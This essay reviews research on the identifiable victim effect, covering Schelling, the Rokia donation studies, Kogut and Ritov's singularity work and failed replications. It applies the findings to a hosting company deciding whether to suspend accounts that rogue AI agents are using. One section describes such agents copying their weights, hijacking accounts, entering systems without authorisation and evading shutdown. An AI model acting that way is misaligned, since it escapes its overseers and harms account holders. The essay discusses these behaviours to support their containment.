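# The identifiable victim effect and decisions to shut down rogue AI agents

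## Named victims, statistical victims and the decision to cut off a rogue agent

The identifiable victim effect is the claim that people give more sympathy and help to a particular person in trouble than to an equal or larger number of people known only as statistics. Psychologists and economists have studied it mostly through charitable donations. It may also apply to a newer kind of decision, in which a company or government cuts off accounts or servers that AI systems are using without permission, and some ordinary people lose service too.

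Suppose a hosting company, which rents out computers and storage over the internet, has flagged 10,000 accounts. Rogue AI agents run most of them, but 300 belong to ordinary customers, and the security staff cannot quickly tell which are which. The company can suspend all 10,000 tonight, in which case the 300 customers would lose their files for a week, or it can spend a week checking while the agents carry on. That week of activity would expose five million people elsewhere to a one in 10,000 chance each of the same loss, which comes to about 500 people. On a plain count, the company should suspend the accounts. But the 300 customers have names and some will call the company by morning, whereas nobody can say who the 500 would be.

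### Schelling's distinction

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished identified victims from statistical ones in a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens with the essay's best-known passage. Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, and he expected strangers to swamp the post office with small change for her. He then imagined a report that without a sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts will decline and preventable deaths will rise by a barely perceptible amount. In that case, he wrote, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks." The girl is an identified victim, a particular person already determined to be the one at risk. The future hospital patients are statistical victims, people who will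 suffer harm but whom others know only as part of a number or a probability.

Banzhaf (2013) recounts in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* that Schelling wanted to value public spending on safety without putting a price on a person, not to explain generosity. This problem had troubled the RAND Corporation since its early bombing plans gave no weight to the lives of aircrews. Schelling proposed asking what a lower probability of death is worth to the people at risk. Banzhaf's example uses the same arithmetic as the hosting case. If cleaner air in a city of one million cuts each resident's risk of early death by one in 500,000, the policy should save two lives, yet each resident sees only a tiny change in their own odds.

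Schelling also wrote in the essay that the death of a particular person stirs "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe, responsibility and religion", and that most of this vanishes when the death is statistical. He did not test this with an experiment. Nearly thirty years later, Jenni and Loewenstein wrote that nobody had yet listed or tested the possible causes of the difference.

The girl in Schelling's example needs rescue, whereas a suspended customer suffers a harm that somebody chose to inflict. The identifiable victim effect may cover both cases. *The identified person bias* (2015), a blog post on a 2015 book about the subject, defines the effect to include a greater inclination both to assist identified people and to avoid harming them. Cutting off a rogue agent is a preventive measure, and *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (2015), the Petrie-Flom Center's notice of the same book,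 says that the effect makes societies spend reactively and favour treatment over prevention.

### Four things under one name

Writers often use "identifiable victim effect" for several claims at once. The hosting case requires separating these claims, because one may apply to a suspension when another does not.

Identification, in the narrow sense, means only that the victim is already a particular person. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, isolated the effect of identification in a laboratory game. Each student received $10, and half of them, chosen by lot, then lost it. Those who kept their money could share it with a student who had lost theirs. Some drew their counterpart's number just before deciding how much to give, and others just after. Students who already had a number gave more, although nobody learned their counterpart's name, age or face.

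The singularity effect is the claimed tendency to help one victim more than a group with the same need. In *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making*, Wiss, Andersson and colleagues (2015) criticize researchers for using "singularity" and "identification" interchangeably, and they varied the two separately. Their subjects chose whether a real donation of measles vaccine would go to one child, which was the default, or to five others. In some versions the single child had a name, an age and a photograph, and the five were also either named or not. Naming the single child lowered the share of people who chose that child from 37% to 26% in the first Swedish experiment, made little difference in the second, and roughly doubled the odds of choosing that child in the American one. Across all versions, about a third of subjects kept the vaccine for the single child.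 So people can favor one person over five even when that person is unnamed, and adding a name does not reliably strengthen this preference when the choice is explicit.

Vividness is how concrete and emotionally striking the information about a victim is. Jenni and Loewenstein give the example of Jessica McClure, a toddler who was trapped in a well for 58 hours in 1987. Television covered the rescue live, and her family received over $700,000. A row in a customer database identifies a person without being vivid.

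The last claims concern the number of victims. Compassion fade is the claim that sympathy or help declines as the number of victims rises, and psychic numbing is the claim that people feel less for each further life as the number at stake grows. The proportion effect is the tendency to value saving lives more when they are a larger share of those at risk. Jenni and Loewenstein illustrate it with air travel: 120 expected deaths a year are a tiny fraction of the millions who fly, but 120 deaths in one crash can be everyone on board. They tested four possible causes of the identifiable victim effect (vividness, certainty, proportion, and whether the judgement comes before or after the event), and only proportion received strong support. Their subjects rated or compared written scenarios rather than making real decisions about donations or policy.

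In the hosting company's case, the 300 customers are identified as soon as the suspension takes effect. They become vivid only if somebody tells their story, and singular only if that story is about one of them. Proportion favors them from the start, because all 300 are affected, compared with 500 out of five million.

### How big is an effect?

Two measures recur in this literature. The first, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread within a group. The second, r, is a correlation, which runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one, with a minus sign if the relation is inverse. In Small and Loewenstein's game, students who drew a number after deciding gave $2.12 on average, and those who drew it first gave $3.42. The standard deviation was about $2.19, so d is 1.30 / 2.19, or 0.59, which corresponds to an r of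 about 0.28. By the usual rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The groups had only 37 and 39 people, however, so a true d anywhere from about 0.1 to 1 would fit the data. Journals also publish striking results more readily than dull ones, so a first estimate tends to be too high. Repeating a study, preferably with more people, shows whether the result holds and how large it is. Small and Loewenstein tested the idea outside the laboratory with letters asking 234 people in Pittsburgh to donate towards a house for a poor family. The average gift was $2.93 when the letter said the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 when it said the charity would do so later. The difference is a d of about 0.26, less than half the laboratory figure. Researchers have also repeated the field's best-known experiment, which asked for donations to a girl called Rokia.

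### Rogue agents, suspensions and takedowns

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that can take actions with software tools as well as answer questions. It is rogue when it acts on real computers outside the control or permission of the people responsible for it. An attack program that does what its criminal operator wants is therefore not a rogue agent, though the company whose servers it is using may be unable to tell the difference.

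The research nonprofit METR produced an influential account of the danger in 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites METR for the worry that future systems might acquire computing power, copy their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers, and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Part of this is no longer hypothetical. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all acknowledged that their models entered real computer systems without authorisation during research or security tests. Meta blamed its incident on a misconfiguration by an outside testing firm, and none of the companies had released the agents to operate on their own.

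A self-sustaining population of rogue agents remains a forecast. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for agents that copy themselves, acquire computing power and evade shutdown, and so keep running without authorisation. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one command. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports his warning and notes that officials and companies found no evidence that such agents caused the American technology outages that November.

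An agent of this kind needs processors to run on, which it can rent or steal. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes an attack tool whose operators route its work through strangers' AI services. The strangers pay, while the operators stay anonymous and avoid the bans that a provider would impose on their own accounts. A rogue agent would gain the same advantages by hijacking ordinary accounts. In July 2026, OpenAI's agent compromised accounts on four services, as TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

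The defender has two main tools, suspensions and takedowns. In a suspension, a platform or provider cuts off an account. A takedown means seizing, blocking or switching off servers or internet addresses. Either can hit a bystander, a legitimate user who loses service because of an action aimed at someone or something else. Some bystanders are false positives, whose legitimate accounts the provider's system flagged as abusive. Others own an account that an agent really was using, so they lose their mail, files and billing records even though the flag was correct. Many customers can share one machine or address, so a takedown can also cut them all off.

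The need to act quickly makes the decision harder. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. They also find no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. A provider that acts early has less evidence and will probably affect more bystanders for each rogue agent it stops.

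### The argument for expecting resistance

Put together, these pieces yield an argument that suspensions of this kind will meet resistance. It has four links:

1. The bystanders can be named.
2. Nobody can name the people whom the suspension spares.
3. Naming the bystanders raises sympathy for them.
4. That sympathy turns into opposition, and the opposition changes the decision.

People will object to losing service with or without the identifiable victim effect. The effect matters only if 300 named customers provoke more resistance to a shutdown than 300 unnamed ones would.

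The first link looks secure. A customer who loses an account learns of it within hours, knows which company did it, and has invoices and screenshots to prove it. The loss is certain and has already happened, and Jenni and Loewenstein note that judging a harm after the event makes responsibility and blame more prominent. A test of the link would count how many people affected by real suspensions ever appeared in public under their own names, and how soon.

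A break-in that never happens, by contrast, leaves nobody to interview. Even a year later the company could not identify any of the 500, because no record separates them from the rest of the five million. Jenni and Loewenstein describe the same imbalance in the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement, where opponents could point to specific workers who would lose their jobs, while supporters could point only to additional jobs that would presumably appear somewhere. In the "three strikes" sentencing debate, however, they report that supporters of the tougher law named past victims whom it would have protected. Defenders of a suspension could likewise point to people the rogue agent harmed last week, if those people are willing to speak.

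The third link is psychological. Small and Loewenstein found that people gave more when the recipient had already been determined, with nothing else changed. People have far more to respond to in a customer with a shop, a family and a photograph in the local paper. Small and Loewenstein thought fuller identification would probably have stronger effects outside the laboratory, though they warned against assuming so. Reporters usually lead with a single person, which would also strengthen the response. To test this directly, researchers could describe the same suspension to two groups, name a bystander to only one, and compare how far each group supports it.

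The sympathy must also influence whoever decides. Those who think it does can point to 1988, when, as Jenni and Loewenstein recall, a multinational effort spent millions to free three grey whales from the Arctic ice while Japan's whaling industry was spending millions to hunt whales. A hosting company has more reason than most to give in, because it hears from the customers it has cut off and gets no thanks from the people it has protected. Even a delay could defeat the shutdown if the agents use the extra days to move to other servers. The relevant evidence in real cases is therefore what the provider did after the complaints arrived, especially whether it lifted the whole suspension or quietly restored only the accounts of those who complained.

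## The Rokia donation experiment and its replication

The claim that naming bystanders raises sympathy for them comes mostly from experiments on charitable gifts. In the best-known experiment, people on an American campus could donate part of the $5 they had just earned. They gave more than twice as much when the appeal showed a seven-year-old girl named Rokia as when it gave statistics about millions of hungry people. Later studies with far more participants have mostly found a much smaller difference or none.

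### A victim with only a number

Donors can learn a victim's age, sex or looks from a name or a photograph, and they may respond to those details rather than to the fact that the victim is a particular person. Small and Loewenstein therefore had their students draw only a number. Similar shares of the students who already had a counterpart and those who had yet to draw one gave nothing (15% and 19%). But 46% of the students who already had a counterpart gave away half their money or more, against 19% of the others. Having a particular victim seems to have made willing givers more generous without persuading more students to give.

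Fundraising letters in Pittsburgh described four real families on Habitat for Humanity's waiting list, including a painter with an eight-year-old at home and a mother of four whose roof leaked. Every reader saw the same four descriptions, and none learned which family would get the house. When the charity had already chosen the family, 69.5% of readers donated, compared with 56.9% when it had not.

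The statistical evidence for both results is modest. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if determining the victim made no difference, is below 0.05. The p-value was 0.02 for the laboratory gap and 0.05 for the gap in average gifts to the housing charity. In the laboratory, Small and Loewenstein also assigned whole groups of ten students to the same version, so the students' decisions were less independent than the statistical test assumed.

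Small and Loewenstein also did not find out why people gave more. They showed the housing letters to another 42 students, who rated their sympathy for the family, their sense of responsibility for it and how far they had imagined its situation. The ratings barely differed between the two versions. Small and Loewenstein suggested that people engage less emotionally with a charity when they only imagine giving, a possibility that matters for judging the later replication.

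The hosting case closely resembles this design. The 300 legitimate accounts are already determined, though the staff cannot yet identify them, just as Habitat had already picked a family it did not reveal. The 500 have not yet been determined. If the result holds, the 300 have an advantage before any of them has phoned the company.

### Rokia and the statistics

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) asked whether people could learn to treat identifiable and statistical victims alike. Most later papers cite it as 2007, the year it appeared in print. The study was motivated by cases where donors had quickly given money that might have done more good elsewhere, including £275,000 for Ali Abbas, an Iraqi boy wounded in the war, and over $48,000 to rescue a dog adrift on a ship in the Pacific.

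All four experiments used the same procedure. A researcher paid people on or around a Pennsylvania campus five one-dollar bills for a survey about technology, then handed them a letter about Save the Children, an aid charity. They could seal any part of the $5 in an envelope, and the charity received the money. Some letters contained only statistics, reporting that food shortages affected more than three million children in Malawi and that over 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food immediately. Others had a photograph of Rokia, described her as a desperately poor girl from Mali, and said that any gift would go to her.

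The table gives the average gift in three of the experiments.

| Experiment | What came with the appeal | Rokia | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson (121 people) | Nothing | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| | A lesson on the identifiable victim effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Combined appeal (159 people) | Nothing | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| | Rokia and the statistics together | $1.43 | – |
| Prompts (165 people) | Questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
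| | Arithmetic questions | $1.19 | $1.54 |

Without the lesson, participants gave an average of $1.66 more when shown Rokia than when shown the statistics, a d of roughly 0.9. That is larger than either of Small and Loewenstein's effects, but the comparison combines identification, vividness, singularity and proportion. Rokia has a name and a photograph, she is one child rather than millions, and a few dollars could plausibly change her life but not Ethiopia's.

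The lesson was a short paragraph telling people that they tend to react more strongly to specific people than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as the example. It halved the gifts to Rokia and left gifts to statistical victims about the same. Small and colleagues wrote that insight seemed to make people more callous in this situation.

They then worried that readers had taken "more strongly" to mean "too strongly" and had cut their gifts to please the researchers. So they gave another 99 people one of two versions of the lesson, saying either that people react more to individuals or that people react less to statistics. Average gifts in the four groups ranged from $1.00 to $1.43, with no significant difference by wording or by type of victim.

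The combined appeal gave donors both Rokia's story and the figures, but it raised less money than her story alone. Small and colleagues thought the figures had reminded donors of everyone their gift would not reach. A hosting company could similarly answer a customer's story with the number of people the suspension protected. On this evidence, that would reduce sympathy for the customer without creating any for the people protected.

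In the prompts experiment, people first answered either arithmetic questions, such as how far an object moving at five feet a minute travels in 360 seconds, or questions about feelings, such as what single word describes their reaction to "baby". People gave Rokia about half as much after the arithmetic as after the feelings questions. The experiment had no group without a prompt, so it cannot show whether the arithmetic lowered gifts or the feelings questions raised them. But the arithmetic probably lowered gifts, because the $2.34 given after the feelings questions is nearly the same as the $2.38 given with no prompt in the combined-appeal experiment.

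Small and colleagues concluded that an identified victim stirs feelings that deliberate thought can dampen, whereas statistics stir little feeling. Their direct evidence about feelings is weak. In the lesson experiment, people rated how upset, sympathetic, touched and morally responsible they felt, and those ratings did not differ significantly between people who saw Rokia and people who saw the statistics. Feelings correlated more strongly with gifts among people who saw Rokia without the lesson (.55) than in the other groups (.33 to .39), but with about 30 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

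Deliberation can also make people more generous. Small and colleagues cite an experiment in which people decided whether to subsidize drug treatment for AIDS patients. When a second task kept their minds busy, both liberals and conservatives gave less to patients they blamed for their infection. With time to think, liberals treated blamed and blameless patients equally. A provider's staff might similarly become more generous, after reflection, toward a customer whose weak password had let an agent in.

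Small and colleagues argued that there is no correct value for a life, so the mistake is valuing lives inconsistently. They did not claim that anyone gave Rokia too much, and they thought a poster child may be worth the distortion if it brings in money that nobody would otherwise have given. That defense does not apply to a shutdown, because sympathy for the locked-out customers harms the 500 if it delays the suspension, whereas sympathy for Rokia adds to the total help.

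### The 2024 replication

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, which prevents researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the one that works. The paper appeared in *Collabra: Psychology* in 2024, though some citations, including one by Feldman, date it to 2023.

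Maier and colleagues found no support for the effect. They measured it with partial eta squared (ηp²), the share of the variation in donations that goes with one factor after removing what the other factors explain. In the original lesson experiment, the choice between Rokia and statistics had an ηp² of .06, or 6%. Maier and colleagues got .000, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) from .000 to .003. The top of that range is a twentieth of the original estimate. An interval that narrow requires at least many hundreds of participants, and the original experiment had 121.

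An ηp² of .003 corresponds to an r of about .055. If gifts out of $5 vary as much as they did in Pennsylvania, that is a difference of about 20 cents. The original difference, averaged over people who did and did not have the lesson, was 91 cents. The replication therefore contradicts an effect of the original size but does not rule out a small one.

FORRT's replication atlas, a database of repeated studies, lists the study by Maier and colleagues as the only replication of *Sympathy and callousness* and records the outcome as a failure. It lists no replication of the Maier study itself.

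Defenders of the effect can object that Maier and colleagues asked people what they would give, whereas Small and colleagues let participants donate money they had in hand. Naming a sum costs nothing, so people may name a generous one for any worthy cause, leaving little room for Rokia to attract more. This objection fits a result from Small and Loewenstein, in which 42 students who only imagined giving showed no difference in sympathy where real donors had given different sums.

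The problem with this defense is that people do react emotionally to identified victims in hypothetical settings, but still do not offer more. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* asked people how much they were willing to donate. In three experiments, showing a photograph of a child, with or without a description, did not change the amount. In a fourth, people who read a personal letter from parents to their child with cancer offered less than those who read an account of a hospital's work. Yet identification affected emotion in all three experiments that measured it alongside these comparisons. Small and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which gifts differed but reported feelings did not. In a dispute over a suspension, readers might feel sorry for a named shopkeeper without changing their support for the shutdown.

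How much the objection matters also depends on who is deciding. A hypothetical question models the decision of someone answering a poll about a suspension well, because that person gives up nothing either way, but it is a worse model of the decision of a manager who could lose the customer.

### Mailings that raised real money

If hypothetical gifts explained the failure, appeals for real money should show the effect. Lesner and Rasmussen (2014), in *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving*, tested this with letters to 25,797 past donors to a charity. The letter about a single identifiable victim did not raise significantly more than the letter about a statistical victim. Lesner and Rasmussen also found some evidence that receiving a letter led donors to give less to other campaigns, then or later, but this did not depend on which letter they had received.

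A larger test in India, by contrast, supported the identifiable victim effect. Sudhir, Roy and Cherian (2016), in *Do Sympathy Biases Induce Charitable Giving?*, varied the content of mailings to about 185,000 prospective new donors. The content affected both the number of donors and the amount given, in the predicted direction. In a second experiment, with past donors, the effect was smaller in percentage terms but still clearly significant.

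The kind of recipient may explain part of the conflict. Lesner and Rasmussen wrote only to past donors, who had already decided that the cause deserved money and so had less need to be persuaded by a photograph. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Indian past donors still responded. If it is partly right, however, a locked-out customer's story should sway people who have never thought about rogue agents more than people who already have a firm view of them.

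In *Do people donate more when they perceive a single beneficiary*, Al-Ubaydli and Yeomans (2014) asked people connected with volunteer work for donations, presenting either one beneficiary or many while keeping the actual use of the money the same. Volunteers gave more when they saw one beneficiary, as the effect predicts, but people who benefited from volunteers' labor gave less. Gifts were slightly lower when potential donors personally knew the single beneficiary, though the difference could be due to chance. This fits poorly with the expectation that a suspension will meet the most resistance where people know one of the bystanders, although giving money differs from defending a friend's account.

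### Pooling the studies and correcting for missing ones

The meta-analysis *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) averaged 41 effects from many studies and found an r of .05. This is statistically significant but small, equal to a difference of about 20 cents in a gift out of $5 by the conversion above. It is close to the top of the range consistent with Maier and colleagues' replication.

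In a signed peer review of another team's study, Feldman notes that the three studies with the most statistical power in that collection found almost no effect. One had 12,802 participants and an r of .004. This pattern would be expected if journals had accepted striking results from small studies and rejected dull ones.

Suppose, for example, that identification makes no difference, and 1,000 teams each test it on 60 people, 30 to a group. About 25 teams will find a significant advantage for the identified victim by chance. All 25 will report a d of at least about 0.5, because a smaller difference would not be significant with groups that small. If journals publish only those 25 results, anyone who averages them will conclude that the effect is medium-sized. With 2,000 people in each group, a d of just 0.06 would be significant, so the large published studies will report small effects.

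Statisticians use this relation between study size and result to infer from the published studies what the missing ones probably found. One method is to estimate how much more likely a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one, then give extra weight to the published non-significant results, since each stands in for others that were not published. Another is to plot each study's effect against its imprecision and extrapolate to the effect that a perfectly precise study would find.

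Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the studies in Lee and Feeley's collection with a Bayesian version of this procedure, which fits several models and averages them, weighting each by how well it predicts the data. The models assume either a real effect or none, with or without publication bias. They reported moderate evidence of publication bias and an average r of .002, with an interval from 0 to .004. The data were about 15 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. In the Rokia experiment, an r of .002 would correspond to a difference of less than a cent in the average donation.

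That interval overstates the precision of the estimate, partly because the method includes models that fix the effect at exactly zero, and these pull the estimate towards zero once the data favor them. The estimate is also an average across very different appeals and audiences, so it could be near zero even if there is a real effect in a few of them.

Mailed studies also tend to produce a tiny r even when a letter is a useful improvement, because hardly anyone answers a charity letter. If one letter raises the share of people who donate from 2% to 2.5%, the charity gains a quarter more donors, yet r is only about .017. A near-zero r from thousands of letters is therefore weaker evidence against the effect than the same r from a laboratory. It is still some evidence against it, because by the same arithmetic an r of .002 would mean only about 3% more donors.

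This evidence weighs against a large general effect. The original experiments were small, the one recorded replication failed, and the largest studies in the meta-analysis found effects near zero. The Indian mailings are the best reason to think that the effect is real in some settings. *Psychological Mechanisms and Impacts of the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2026), a review published in June in a volume of conference proceedings, still gives the older account, describing the gap between responses to one person's pain and to large anonymous groups as "a major paradox in behavioral science".

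### Which victims draw the extra help

Lee and Feeley found that the effect appeared reliable mainly in studies with a single victim, or where the victim was a child in poverty, shown in a photograph, who bore little responsibility for the need, or where the appeal asked for money. These conditions closely match the Rokia appeal. Many appeals share several of these features, so it is hard to say which of them matters. Publication bias may also be worst among small studies modeled on a famous result.

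A customer who has lost access to a hosting account fits few of these conditions. The customer may well be blameless, but is usually an adult and needs the account and its files back, not food or a donation. A children's clinic locked out of its appointment system would come closer, though press coverage would still have to supply the photograph.

Policy support resembles a decision to suspend an AI agent more than a donation does. *The elusive power of the individual victim* measured emotional responses and policy support as well as individual helping, and its experiments found no advantage for an appeal about one victim over an appeal about many. The paper raises the possibility that a single identified victim moves people who think less analytically while statistics move others, so that the two reactions cancel out in a mixed sample. That would fit the drop in donations to Rokia after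 people answered arithmetic questions. It would also mean that a security team weighing 300 against 500 is less exposed to the effect than the public reading about it, though none of these experiments studied security teams.

A name can also make people less willing to help a victim. In India, a surname often reveals a person's caste, and a post by the research institute r.i.c.e., *What makes people give... and to whom?*, describes joint work with the economist Ashwini Deshpande in which people were reluctant to give to low-caste recipients once they knew their names. Small and Loewenstein used numbers instead of names in their game to prevent such reactions. A news story about a locked-out customer can't prevent them, since readers will learn the customer's name, nationality, trade and perhaps careless choice of password.

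## One sick child or eight: the singularity effect

The appeal in the Rokia experiment gave the girl's name and face and also presented only one child, so the experiment cannot show whether donors responded to her identity or to the number of victims. The difference matters when a suspension locks out hundreds of customers, even if all of them have names. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, varied the two separately and concluded that identifying victims increases donations only when there is a single victim. A much larger replication, published in 2024, did not find this pattern.

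### The eight children in Jerusalem

Later researchers repeated the second of the paper's three experiments. In it, 112 undergraduates at the Hebrew University read about one or more sick children in a medical center whose lives were in danger. A new drug could cure the disease, but donors would have to raise 1.5 million shekels, about $300,000, to pay for it. Some students read about one child and others about eight, and the drug cost the same either way. Some saw names, ages and photographs, while the rest learned only how many children were ill. The students then wrote down how much they would give, with no upper limit and no real money involved.

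Kogut and Ritov cropped the photographs of single children from the group portrait and varied which child they showed, so the same faces appeared alone and in the group. The drug would go to all eight children or to none, which ruled out the proportion effect because donors could help the same share of those at risk whether they saw one child or eight.

The table gives the average sums, in shekels, for this study and two others with the same story. The real donations come from a companion paper, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005), in which Kogut and Ritov let students give away any part of 20 shekels they had just earned.

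| Experiment | One child, unidentified | One child, identified | Eight children, unidentified | Eight children, identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study (hypothetical) | 47.2 | 83.9 | 44.1 | 43.5 |
| Second study (hypothetical) | 36.1 | 52.9 | 45.4 | 29.9 |
| Companion paper (real donations) | 6.6 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 5.0 |

In the second study, identification raised the average offer for one child by about 17 shekels and lowered the offer for eight by about 15. The effect of identification thus depended on the number of victims, which statisticians call an interaction. The interaction was significant (p below .009) and accounted for about 6% of the variation in offers (ηp² = .062). The rise for the single child was also significant on its own, but the fall for the group was not.

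Still, nearly half of the interaction comes from that drop in gifts to the identified group. Kogut and Ritov had predicted that names and faces would have no effect on gifts to a group. The drop was also significant in the real-money experiment, where 42% of students who saw the eight identified children gave nothing, compared with 23% of those who read about eight unidentified ones. Kogut and Ritov called the cause of the drop an open question.

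The samples were also small, with about 28 readers for each version of the second study. The offers for one child varied so much that their standard deviation exceeded their average. If one student had offered 250 shekels instead of 50, the group's average would have risen by about seven shekels. Kogut and Ritov analyzed the logarithms of the offers, which limits the influence of large ones.

The first study, with 247 students, added the identifying details one at a time. A child with a name and an age drew 73 shekels, which was not significantly different from the 47 for a child with neither. Only the version with a photograph differed significantly from that 47. If this holds for a hosting company, a list of 300 customers' names gives the public little to respond to.

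A donor might also reasonably favor the single child because one family facing a $300,000 bill seems more desperate than eight families sharing it. Kogut and Ritov tested this explanation in two further studies. In one, 166 students judged the money equally likely to be raised in all four versions. In the other, 67 students read a version in which the drug cost 200,000 shekels for one child and 1.6 million for eight. They still offered more for the single child, 39 shekels compared with 28.

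### Why one person may be easier to feel for

Kogut and Ritov based their explanation on research into how people form impressions. We expect one person's traits and circumstances to fit together, so we take in more of the details, combine them as we read, and reach quicker and more confident judgements. We do not expect this of eight strangers, so their names and faces remain separate details. On this account, readers of the single child's story are more likely to imagine the child's situation, and the distress they then feel leads them to give.

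The students' ratings partly support distress as an explanation. On a scale from 1 to 7, average distress was 5.3 for the identified single child and 4.0 for the unidentified one, but 4.4 for the group whether or not the children had names and faces. Students who reported more distress also offered more (r = .30). When Kogut and Ritov adjusted for distress, the interaction weakened (p = .077), as expected if distress explains some of it. Ratings of sympathy and compassion, however, hardly differed between versions. Kogut and Ritov suspected that social norms lead nearly everyone to claim sympathy for a sick child.

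These students rated their feelings after naming a donation amount, so they may have reported whatever distress would justify it. In a third study, 78 students rated their feelings first and then gave real money, an average of 6.4 shekels to an identified child and 3.2 to an identified group (d ≈ 0.7). Distress was again higher for the single child (d ≈ 0.5).

Evidence from outside charity is less consistent. A 1990 study found that doctors were more likely to order an extra test when considering one patient than when considering a group of similar patients. This is similar to the difference between a support agent handling one customer's complaint and a security team setting a rule for thousands. But Kogut and Ritov note that two later studies failed to reproduce the result.

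The singularity effect may also require serious need. In another of their experiments, 227 students read about gifted two-year-olds who could join an expensive study program. When the text described a very poor family, students offered 80 shekels for an identified child and 21 for an unidentified one. When it did not mention money, they offered 27 and 23. The evidence that need made the difference was marginal (p = .059), and the offers behind the average of 80 varied enormously. If the effect does require serious need, describing one locked-out customer instead of a group will usually move readers little more, because most of these customers have lost something valuable but are in no danger. A shop owner who cannot pay the staff on Friday has a need closer to the sick child's.

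### Seeing both options side by side

In all these comparisons, each student saw only one option, which psychologists call separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, the same person sees the options together, and preferences can reverse. Kogut and Ritov cite an experiment in which people would pay more to save dolphins than to prevent skin cancer among farm workers when they judged each cause alone, but preferred the workers when they judged both. Feelings dominate when people judge one thing by itself, and a number such as eight is hard to evaluate without another number to compare it with.

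Kogut and Ritov let 185 students donate from their 20 shekels. Some could give to one identified child, some to a group of seven others, and some saw both on the same page and could give to either. The researchers left the single child out of the group because anyone who preferred a child to a group containing that child would be placing no value on the rest.

Students who saw only one appeal gave 9.5 shekels to the single child and 5.6 to the group of seven. When students saw both appeals and could divide their money freely, they gave 2.5 to the child and 3.0 to the group, which is no real difference. Of the 37 who gave anything, 20 split it equally. When students had to choose one recipient, the group received 5.3 shekels and the child 2.3, with 45% of students giving to the group and 23% to the child.

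Most students who gave in the forced choice picked the seven children, reversing the preference for a single child, but about a third still picked the one child. That is close to the share of Wiss and colleagues' subjects who kept the vaccine for one child instead of sending it to five.

Seeing both appeals also reduced the students' total giving, to 5.5 shekels when they could split the money freely and 7.6 when they had to choose one appeal, compared with 9.5 from students who saw only the lone child. The Rokia appeal similarly raised less when the letter included the statistics.

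The reversal has held up better than the original effect. In *Victim Number Effects in Charitable Giving*, Garinther, Arrow and Razavi (2021) ran three online experiments with 1,348 people and found that the usual preference for a single victim reversed when people evaluated appeals jointly. Researchers now treat the way people decide as a variable. In *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, Erlandsson (2023) tested seven supposed biases in helping, including the identifiable victim effect, under separate evaluation, joint evaluation and forced choice with 9,187 people.

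### The replication with 1,835 people

The preregistered 2024 replication repeated the 112-student experiment with 2,003 Americans recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers analyzed data from 1,835 of them after exclusions. Participants read about one or eight sick children who needed a drug costing $500,000. They imagined that they had just earned $5 and chose how many whole dollars to give.

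In the replication, people offered about the same for one child as for eight, and about the same whether or not they saw names and photographs. The interaction between number and identification had an ηp² of .00, compared with .062 in the original Jerusalem study. Distress and empathic concern showed no interaction either. The sample was large enough to detect an interaction less than a sixth the size of the original with 95% probability, so the null result is unlikely to be due to chance.

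The replication also added two versions that gave the identified children a nationality, with some participants seeing American children and others seeing the same faces with Russian names. Participants offered less for the Russian children than for the American ones (d = −0.24) or for unidentified children (d = −0.19). The gap with identified children of no stated nationality was similar (d = −0.17) but just missed significance. Participants also reported less distress and less concern for the Russian children. Thus identification made a difference only when it marked the victims as foreign, and it then reduced the amount offered.

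Kogut and Ritov had warned that their victims were attractive young children from the students' own society, and that the advantage of a single identified victim might be confined to such an in-group. The replication tested this too, and found no advantage for a single American child over eight.

The replication has three possible weaknesses. The $5 was imaginary, though this matters less because the money in the original was imaginary too. The researchers had slightly blurred the photographs to protect the children's identities, which might have weakened their appeal, especially as the first study in Jerusalem found that only a photograph made a significant difference. The most serious weakness is that the replication capped donations at $5, whereas the original let students name any sum. The average answer was about $3, but in the version with identified American children, 36% of participants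 chose the maximum. If some of them would have given more to a single child, the scale could not record it.

But the ceiling probably did not hide a large effect, because the same scale detected the Russian children's disadvantage, which had a d of about 0.2. An effect as large as those Kogut and Ritov found with real money, where d ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9, should have shown up. The ceiling might have hidden a small effect.

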